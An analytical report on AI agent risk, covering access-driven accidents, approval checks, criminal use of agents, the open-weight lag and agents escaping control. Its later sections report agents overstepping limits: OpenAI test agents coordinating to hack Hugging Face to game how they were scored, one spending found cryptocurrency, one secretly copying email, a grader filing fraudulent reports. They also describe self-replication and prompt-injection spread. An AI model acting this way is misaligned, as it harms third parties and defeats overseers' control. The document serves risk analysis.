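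In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) identified 162 Reddit posts, out of more than 25,000, and 180 entries in OpenClaw's public bug tracker in which users and developers described concrete security problems. Access control failures were among the most common. This supports the idea that access matters, but the reports are unverified, and people who post about security on Reddit may be more careful than average.

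### Careful deployers have accidents too

Greenberg's *65% of Orgs Reported AI Agent-related Incidents Last Year* describes a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which nearly two thirds of organisations reported such an incident. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in the subject, and an "agent-related incident" can be much less serious than losing a database. Even so, a share this high would be surprising if only the most permissive deployers had accidents.

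Anthropic's announcement describes a better test, an experiment on supervision itself. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

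The announcement compares this with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People refused only six that the classifier would have let through. From these counts one can work out how much riskier it is to have no check at all:

| Check | Dangerous commands that got through | Risk without any check, relative to this one |
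|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 86% | 1.2 times |
| The classifier reviews each action | 11% | 9 times |
| Both | 10% | 10 times |

The human check added little to the classifier. People caught 13.6% of all dangerous commands but only about 5% of those the classifier missed, so the two checks tended to fail on the same commands. Together, these two common checks reduce the risk by a factor of about ten, far less than the factor of 8,000 in the earlier example with three independent checks.

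The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may check more carefully when their own company's data are at stake. Anthropic was also making the case for a product. But Anthropic also found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, and most careful-looking deployers rely on those prompts or something like them. If supervision were the only difference between deployers, the permissive 1% would contribute a small part of the total hazard.

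Access can make a far larger difference. An agent with an account-wide token can delete a live database in seconds, while an agent without credentials for that database can't delete it directly, however little anyone supervises it. Jeremy Turner, who leads threat research at SecurityScorecard, says in a separate article from the company that the consequences of using OpenClaw depend on how much permission users gave it. If a small group of deployers is thousands of times as risky as the rest, the reason is more likely to be what their agents can access than how often the deployers click "approve".

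Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, which looks like the more careful setting, and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates don't measure the relative safety of the two modes, because Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions it flagged in each, and different kinds of people may choose each one. The comparison also leaves out sessions with no checks, which matter most for permissive deployers.

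Similar underlying mistakes have led to near misses at Anthropic itself. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed ongoing training runs. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to set up full administrative control. The classifier stopped both. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action, though some of those actions were presumably harmless.

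Agents at careful companies therefore also attempt dangerous actions, and the number of attempts grows with how much work the agents do. The agents' access and the checks on their actions determine how many of those attempts cause damage. Since the hazard rate is a sum over deployers, total accidents rise with use even if nobody becomes less careful. Volume also helps explain why deleted databases are so prominent in the early cases. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

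### What incident lists leave out

Published lists of accidents cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of volume, because they omit deployers who had no accidents and accidents that nobody disclosed. One of the more systematic lists, compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, contained 59 publicly reported incidents by 30 October 2026. In each, an agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. The incidents range from attacks through software suppliers to escapes from closed test environments. AI developers' own tests raise the separate question of uncontrolled agents.

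IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of these incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% (about seven) with the exact model and version. Across the list, 92% of the core details about how deployers had set up their agents were missing or incomplete, and those details are needed to tell a permissive deployer from an ordinary one.

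Even complete accounts would need a comparison group. Suppose that 80% of the companies on such a list had left a broad token where their agent could find it. If only 10% of similar companies without accidents had done the same, the odds of an accident would be 36 times as high with a broad token as without one. If 60% had, the odds would be less than three times as high. Railway could make this comparison for its own customers if it kept records of which ones had account-wide tokens and used agents.

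Public incident records may make small, informal deployers look more accident-prone than they are, because a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect may disclose less. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, notes the broad token and the harm to car-rental companies in its entry on PocketOS. It could include the token because Crane and Railway had both published accounts of what happened. Crane wrote his within about a day, and Lemkin posted about his accident as it unfolded.

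Delays in disclosure also distort the lists. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days in Manifold's list, so about half of the incidents that began around 21 August would still have been undisclosed on 30 October. The real delay is probably longer, because the median leaves out incidents that companies haven't disclosed and may never disclose. An apparent fall in accidents over the latest two or three months would therefore be weak evidence that accidents had become rarer, and the first serious accident of a new kind could happen months before anybody outside the company knows.

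### Permissive settings or volume of use?

There is fairly good evidence that the first accidents happen before the typical firm adopts agents. Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's data in July 2025, and half a year later Anthropic still described agent adoption as in its early days. The PocketOS case shows that one small company's agent can disrupt many other businesses, whether or not they use agents themselves.

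The evidence gives less support to the idea that a tiny, unusually reckless group causes these accidents. The deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS could not have happened without wide access, but Crane had not knowingly granted it, and the weaknesses were partly in products that other customers also used. At Meta, the agent only had to post on a forum. Stopping the most permissive 1% of deployers would probably have delayed the first accident of this size only slightly, because many others were taking similar risks.

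The result could be different for much worse accidents. SaaStr and PocketOS both got their data back, and Meta denied that anyone had misused what its agent helped to expose. For an agent to permanently destroy a hospital's critical records, for instance, backups and access controls would usually have to be missing or fail as well, and deployers may differ much more in how many of these safeguards they lack. There are still too few public cases of such severe accidents to test this.

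If dangerous access is common and often accidental, suppliers can prevent more ordinary accidents by changing their defaults than anyone can by searching for reckless deployers. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API to keep every deleted volume for 48 hours, which protects even customers who don't know what their tokens can do.

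## Does misuse of agents wait for ordinary firms to adopt them?

Misuse can begin before ordinary firms adopt agents, because it requires only a capable agent, access to it and someone who intends to misuse it. A fraudster can start the evening they get access, while a firm that wants agents to handle its invoices must also choose a supplier, satisfy its lawyers, connect the agent to old software, retrain staff and decide who does what afterwards. Safer default settings protect users who leave them unchanged, but they don't stop someone who wants to cause harm and will change any setting that gets in the way.

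Criminals can also use much less reliable agents than firms can. An agent that breaks into one in ten of the websites it attacks is useful to a thief, because the failed attempts waste little more than computing time, whereas no firm would keep an invoicing agent that failed nine times out of ten.

### Slow diffusion, fast misuse

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly, as electricity and the internet did. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain why misuse need not be slow too. Their forecast for jobs depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, which takes time because it requires new products, reorganised workplaces and regulation. Attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology, and Kapoor and Narayanan see misuse as depending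 on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Citing their work on slow diffusion as a reason to expect little misuse therefore misreads it.

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about the economy so far, noting in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that US growth is average and unemployment is under 5%. He disagrees with them about the dangers. As they describe his argument, AI models develop abilities that even their developers didn't foresee, so earlier technologies are a poor guide and governments are justified in keeping some products off the market.

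Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions would be costly and would not last. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because the enriched uranium that bombs need is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. When the first worms spread across the internet, companies paid people to report bugs, automated their testing and got better at patching, without anyone having to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI, and think the US government has done too little to prepare.

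Neither side expects misuse of agents to begin only after ordinary firms adopt them. Much of their disagreement is about whether restrictions can keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it long enough to justify the restrictions' drawbacks.

### When does a capability reach people who would misuse it?

The risk of accidents depends on how many deployers give agents dangerous access, whereas the risk of misuse depends on the least restricted access available to someone who intends misuse. If ten companies sell equally capable agents and nine refuse to help with fraud, a fraudster will use the tenth. The companies that supply agents are therefore a weakest link in Varian's sense, though the deployers who have accidents are not.

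Most leading AI companies keep their best models on their own servers, so they can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw a model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an *open-weight* model, and its developer permanently loses most of those options on release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training. In AISI's tests of two leading open-weight models, safeguards were barely an obstacle.

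Misusers therefore get a new capability when somebody gets past a closed model's safeguards or when a comparable open-weight model comes out, whichever happens first. Neither date depends on the share of firms that use agents. Suppose a company releases the first model with some dangerous ability on 1 January, and open-weight models are four to seven months behind. Misusers get the ability in January if the company's safeguards fail immediately, and between May and August if they hold perfectly.

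AISI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, have each estimated the lag for cyberattacks. Epoch AI lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
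| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's mid-2026 figures are for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was the best open-weight model AISI had tested. AISI is more confident in the result for short tasks than in the result for simulated networks, because it has only a few such networks and they have no active defenders. It concluded that the gap had narrowed since 2025. But Epoch's October estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 is back within the 2025 range, so a lasting trend is doubtful.

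A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by the length of the hacking tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. For models released since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. The open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the leading models, so it could complete tasks only about half as long. This helps explain why CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model that helped with attacks without objecting, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

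Many people who can download a large open-weight model can't run it at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year. Someone with modest equipment who wants no company to see what they are doing must wait for these smaller models. For those who rent computing power, price is a small obstacle. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

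### Espionage and crime with agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude to automate 80–90% of their operations. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* calls it the first documented large-scale campaign of its kind. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The group didn't need an open-weight model, and it acted while ordinary firms were still in the early days of adopting agents. But a state-backed group presumably had skilled hackers already, so the case is better evidence that agents can replace hackers' labour than that they can turn beginners into hackers.

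Some attackers in 2026 had fewer resources. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner used agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to breach 14 companies, but left serious flaws in the work.

A hacker who began a campaign in late September got much further. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report, describes how Snorre Fagerland of the security firm NorForge watched the campaign through an agent system that the hacker, like many OpenClaw users, had left exposed to the internet. The hacker gave the agents brief instructions and let them work. By mid-October they had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into over 100, or roughly 8%. Fagerland estimated the cost at about $5,000, or $50 for each company breached. The agents apparently ran on a mixture of DeepSeek's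 models and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the lag in open-weight models had not delayed this hacker.

The damage is much less clear than the number of victims. Deere, which makes farm equipment, had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said that the affected site held only product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, but Fagerland saw another hacker steal a large collection of credit card data. He found about two dozen copies of the same agent software in malicious use, a tiny number of deployers compared with the companies they could attack.

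Other reports suggest that this hacker was not exceptional:

- The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that criminals had been using another freely available agent system since at least August, against targets that included banks, governments and healthcare. It said the system lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, as ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports.
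- A ransomware gang gave agents stolen credentials and let them move through its victims' networks, according to Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*.
- India's national cybersecurity agency warned of attacks that led to unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) calls these attacks "AI-assisted", which may mean that people still did much of the work.

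It is hard to tell how many of these crimes would have happened without agents. Google's analysts, whose findings ETV Bharat also covers, say that attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Agents make the attacks faster, but for now they also leave traces that make the attacks easier to spot. Broad statistics add little because a link to AI, as in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, could mean anything from an agent that runs the whole attack to a chatbot that corrects the spelling in a ransom note. Fagerland's account is stronger evidence because he watched the agents at work.

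The known cases may also make closed models look more popular with criminals than they are. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company could have noticed.

### Biology and physical skill

Some kinds of misuse take more than a capable model, access and intent. In a randomised trial with mid-2025 models, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, about half with AI help and the rest with only the internet. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the others.

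Those percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and it can't show that AI made people worse. About 95% of the novices who had AI help still failed, which is the clearer finding. Reading good instructions did not give them the physical skill the work required. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that biological attacks require materials, specialised equipment and know-how gained through practice, as well as information. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

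Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what novices could do with the best models of late 2026. But if the need for physical skill does delay biological attacks, the delay has little to do with how many firms have adopted agents, and an attack could succeed even when hardly anyone uses them.

### More agents to attack

The companies that the hacker breached in the autumn of 2026 were exposed to attack just by having websites. Other attacks work only on people who run agents, so adoption matters a lot for these. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes OpenClaw add-ons that looked like useful tools but installed software that stole information or mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. An add-on can use whatever permissions the owner has given the agent, so a permissive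 deployer has more to lose.

Stein points out that an agent is more likely to come across malicious instructions if it browses the open web, and that it can carry them out only if it has suitable tools. A firm whose agent only reads the firm's own files and drafts reports is a poor target, but the firm becomes a much better one if the agent also reads emails from strangers and makes payments. These attacks therefore depend on what users let their agents read and do, as well as on the number of users.

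Attacks on people who use agents can have an adoption threshold. Suppose a malicious add-on costs $5,000 to make and distribute, one user in a thousand installs it, and each victim is worth $50. The criminal breaks even at 100,000 users, and at a million users the add-on brings in $50,000. But a single popular product can pass such a threshold while the typical firm uses no agents, and hobbyists count towards it as much as companies do. The more than 575 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw suggest that some criminals thought it had enough users by 2026.

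Larger firms are also becoming targets as they adopt AI. Google's analysts wrote in May 2026 that the AI software ecosystem had become a "primary target" as organisations built language models into their live systems (quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*).

### Defenders have to adopt agents too

Agents can also reduce the harm from misuse. In spring 2026, Google found an attack program that it believes criminals had developed with AI to use against many victims at once. Google worked with the maker of the affected software to fix the flaw before the criminals could use it, as The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports. This is close to Varian's best-shot case.

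A fix protects only those who install it, however, and they may now have less time to do so. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

Most organisations also need defences of their own. Suppose a defensive agent stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against an organisation using it. If attackers choose targets at random, these agents would prevent 18% of successful attacks when 20% of organisations use them, and 81% when 90% do. The benefit at low adoption would be even smaller if attackers looked for unprotected targets.

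Kapoor and Narayanan's separation of misuse from diffusion holds for attackers but only partly for defenders. To defend itself with agents, a hospital has to go through the purchasing, training and reorganisation that attackers skip. They come close to saying this when they warn that resilience requires action by a much wider range of people than non-proliferation does.

Clem Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, is more optimistic about defence. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in during July 2026, and he says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this claim overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's example shows that open-weight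 models can help defenders as well as attackers. But Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff, so its experience is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital could do the same.

Misuse against ordinary targets is still a few-deployer risk, since a handful of people can attack hundreds of companies that use no agents. Attacks through the victims' own agents are a mixed risk and become more profitable as adoption grows. Using agents for defence reduces harm from misuse, so wider adoption could raise or lower the total harm, depending on what firms use their agents for. The most dangerous period may be between when attackers get a new capability and when hospitals, schools and small firms have defences against it. Safeguards and the open-weight lag determine when that period starts, but its end depends largely on how quickly ordinary organisations adopt those defences.

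## Can a few deployers produce an agent that nobody controls?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. No criminal was directing them, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone or noticed in time to stop them.

Agents can escape control to different degrees. In the mildest case, an agent exceeds its authority. It may then continue for hours or months because its deployer doesn't notice or fails to stop it. In the most serious case, it keeps running on, or copies itself to, computers the deployer doesn't control, so shutting down the original doesn't end the problem. A single deployer can cause any of these, but how far a self-copying agent spreads also depends on everyone else.

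### Agents that exceed their authority

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a catalogue kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to hide something.

Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, found 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. That is about 340 in a month, nearly eight times METR's whole catalogue, so the two organisations must be counting different things. "Loss of control" can mean anything from ignoring an instruction to breaking into another company. Some cases never get past preparation. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly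 copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had not run them.

Agents often recognise that they may be doing something they shouldn't. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test on 26 June in which an agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. The agent questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission to use the money, concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and made the payment. Another OpenAI agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The AI model grading that agent's work marked some of the resulting answers correct.

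Grading matters because developers train agents by rewarding success. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, argues that cheating that goes undetected in grading still earns the reward, which makes the agent more likely to cheat again. If he is right, one developer's grading mistakes can make an agent more likely to exceed its authority for every customer who later uses the model, however careful that customer is.

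### Agents that nobody stops in time

The Hugging Face case is by far the best documented. OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack.

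Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they believed the scorer would check whether they had found their answers in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the tests. Over the following week, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

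OpenAI had received several warnings by then, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the tests, but they advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing two days later. The company began stopping the runs only after another alert on 19 July. It then discovered its own part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

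People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem almost eight weeks before anyone stopped it. The company says the leaders handling the July outage did not realise what the message board meant. Calling this stage "unnoticed" is therefore slightly misleading, because the people who notice a problem may not understand it or have the authority to act.

Other leading developers have had breaches. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that a Google Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test in May, and that a Meta model changed another company's internal systems. Anthropic has disclosed four cases. In one, its agent mistook a real business for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, an agent uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

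Anthropic's earliest case, from January, took the longest to find. The agent accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it, but a fault in the test set-up prevented this. It then gained administrator access to a third party's machine and kept collecting credentials until it reached its limit on tokens, the units of text it processes (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). The limit was presumably there to control costs, and no person was involved in ending the intrusion.

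| What happened in 2026 | When the agents acted | When the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July |
| An OpenAI agent spent someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September |
| An Anthropic agent took over a third party's machine | January | August |
| An OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes |

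The last of these shows that fast detection may not be enough. California's attorney general alleges that the training run continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected the problem, because nothing stopped it automatically and human reviewers had not yet intervened.

The allegation comes from a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested the claims. The complaint also cites incidents involving Australian government websites. *Калифорния съди OpenAI* ("California sues OpenAI"), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that the lawsuit covers an attack on the Australian health service.

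### Leading developers as permissive deployers

The deployers in these cases were some of the world's leading AI developers running tests, rather than hobbyists or small firms in a hurry. "Permissive" described the settings of a particular test more than the company that ran it.

OpenAI chose some of those settings deliberately. It ran its hacking tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full capabilities. The company says those safeguards would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but if it's true, the company was a permissive deployer in its own laboratory even though it was cautious with its customers.

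The access at Google, Meta and Anthropic was accidental. All three were using test environments from an outside firm, Irregular, and configuration mistakes left their agents connected to the internet. This resembles PocketOS, where nobody had meant to give the agent a token that could delete the database. Because Irregular was involved each time, the breaches are weaker evidence of carelessness at three separate companies than they first appear.

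The two-part test suggests a few-deployer risk on both counts. These breaches would not have happened if the handful of developers running such tests had stopped or had isolated their agents properly. Wide adoption was not necessary, since the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale, and the breaches could have happened even if the typical firm had never adopted agents. The evidence is stronger here than for ordinary accidents, where many deployers were taking similar risks.

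It makes sense for developers to have the first serious cases, since they get the most capable models before anyone else, run huge numbers of agents, and sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. But they are also unusually good at finding such cases afterwards. Anthropic found its first three by searching 141,000 transcripts. A firm that read a random thousand of those transcripts would most likely have found nothing wrong, and many firms probably don't keep transcripts at all. Similar incidents at ordinary companies could easily be missing from the record.

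The number of known incidents at OpenAI rose throughout the autumn. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on 16 September, and by mid-October the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. California says 27 were public by mid-November and that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80. Most of the 19 dated from May or June, so these totals are a poor guide to how often agents were escaping control in the autumn. The figure of 80 also doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI replied that it had worked seriously and openly to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

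Because so few companies run these tests, changes at one of them can significantly reduce the risk. OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of this work. In November it agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But new safeguards don't always work immediately. The September escape came after an earlier round of security improvements, and on 6 October a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

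If developers stopped the tests altogether, they would lose a way to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Restricting a few developers protects everyone only while nobody else has comparable models. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, which is consistent with the lag of several months between closed and open-weight models.

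### Can an agent outlast its deployer?

OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Although the agents broke into other companies' systems, they still depended on OpenAI's computers. METR found that their activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July.

The behaviour was harder to remove than the agents. When OpenAI rebuilt the damaged service in early July, it also erased the first message board, but within days agents had created another by a different method. The model behind them was being trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks that training may have reinforced some of its habits. Agents also left messages for each other on outside websites, including a teacher's chemistry site. Such messages can remain long after the agents that wrote them have stopped.

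To keep running without its deployer, an agent has to obtain computing power, set up a working copy of itself and deal with problems, including attempts to remove it. Researchers call this *autonomous replication and adaptation*. The agent may copy its instructions and memory but still rely on an AI company's model, in which case the company can cut it off. Or it may run on a copy of the model itself, which nobody can withdraw remotely.

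METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes close to addressing this question directly. METR assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

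METR's judgement is better informed than most because it had access to the companies' best internal models and a good deal of private information. But the companies could redact information or withdraw without saying so, and METR did not release agents to see how long they would survive, so its conclusion was still a judgement about what might happen. It also expected the agents' robustness to increase substantially within months. There were more agents in July than the word "small" suggests, and OpenAI took a week after the breach to discover what they had done.

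In another experiment, researchers built agents around small open-weight models from 2025 and let them copy themselves across a network of vulnerable machines. On each new machine, an agent tried to install its own copy of the model. If the machine couldn't support one, the new agent used the model on the machine it had come from. This shows that self-copying does not require one of the best models.

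The experiment shows much less about survival in real conditions. The network had unusually many weaknesses, and they were easy to exploit, although each occurs in real companies. A real agent would also face security staff who changed their defences when they saw it, and it might have to keep working for months on machines whose owners were trying to remove it. But the test may have understated the danger in one respect, because the agents did not change from one copy to the next. If copies varied, the population could adapt, because variants that escaped detection would make more copies.

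Evaluations that test each step separately are hard to interpret for another reason. Suppose an agent must complete five steps and succeeds at each 80% of the time. It completes the whole sequence in 33% of attempts, but if it can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. The success rate at any single step matters less than whether a failed attempt has no consequences or alerts the people who could stop the next one.

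### Would self-copying agents die out?

Some people who study this risk expect self-copying agents to lose out to better-equipped competitors. AI companies control a large share of the computing power that can run the best models efficiently, and they use those models to find and fix security flaws. A rogue agent would start with a tiny fraction of these resources. It would struggle to improve itself as quickly as the companies improve their models, and it would probably lose to their products when competing for honest work.

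A rogue agent would also have trouble keeping good hardware. The computers that run the best models are valuable, so their owners have good reason to watch for theft. If an agent openly took over a data centre, the operator could switch everything off and start again. If it hid by using only a small part of the machines, it would have less computing power. One forecast from this side of the debate is that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the world's computing power for running AI models.

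Others reply that an agent doesn't have to compete with the best models to survive. It can specialise in breaking into computers, copying itself and avoiding detection, just as a virus only needs to infect and spread. A small model can run on any machine with a decent graphics card. The computing power it steals is free, while every defender has to pay for protection. The agent might also steal access to stronger models, or find criminals willing to rent it hardware.

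The sceptics answer that how easily an agent can break in and hide depends on the defenders. If powerful models repeatedly attack and repair a system, a weaker agent will find few flaws left in it. This argument is persuasive for systems that somebody repairs, but much less so for the old computers at hospitals, factories and small firms, where known flaws can remain open for years. The hacker whose agents broke into roughly 8% of the sites they tried in the autumn of 2026 had many weakly protected targets to choose from.

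The two sides are partly predicting different things. The sceptics have a strong case that early self-copying agents won't overtake the leading AI companies, though they make an exception for companies that neglect security. Their opponents have a good case that specialised agents could survive for a long time on neglected machines. Both could be right, in which case the agents would be a lasting source of crime and disruption but fall well short of a takeover. The two sides still disagree mainly about how quickly ordinary organisations will fix their systems, and whether a leading company could lose control of one of its best models before they do.

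### The spread threshold

An agent that can copy itself will spread in growing numbers if each copy infects, on average, more than one other agent or machine. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R, and when it is below one, the outbreak dies out. The same reasoning applies to a malicious instruction that one agent passes to another, for instance in an email telling the recipient's assistant to forward it to everyone in the address book.

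Suppose, for illustration, that an infected agent contacts 20 other agents before its deployer cleans it up. If 40% of those agents are vulnerable, and the instruction takes hold in 20% of the vulnerable ones it reaches, then

R = 20 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6

Starting from ten infected agents, there are 16 new infections in the first round, about 26 in the second and roughly 1,100 in the tenth. Halving the vulnerable share to 20% lowers R to 0.8. Ten infected agents then cause eight new infections in the first round and fewer in each later round. On average, the outbreak infects about 50 agents in total, including the original ten.

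| Change to the example | R | Does it spread widely? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | Yes, unless it dies out early by chance |
| Half as many agents are vulnerable | 0.8 | No |
| Deployers clean up twice as fast, so each infected agent contacts only 10 others | 0.8 | No |
| Half as many agents are vulnerable, but each contacts 40 others | 1.6 | Yes, unless it dies out early by chance |

In this example, fixing a little over a third of the vulnerable agents also protects the rest, because R drops below 1 once fewer than 25% of all agents are vulnerable. But if wider adoption leads each agent to deal with twice as many others, halving the vulnerable share only keeps R the same.

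The number of careless or malicious deployers affects whether an outbreak starts. Even when R is 1.6, a single infected agent may infect no others. If the number that each agent infects varies randomly around R, following a Poisson distribution, an outbreak from one agent dies out about 36% of the time. With three independent starts, the chance that at least one keeps growing is about 95%. When R is below 1, more starts produce more small outbreaks, but none of them can keep growing.

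The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence that agents can pass goals to one another. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI describes one exchange in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

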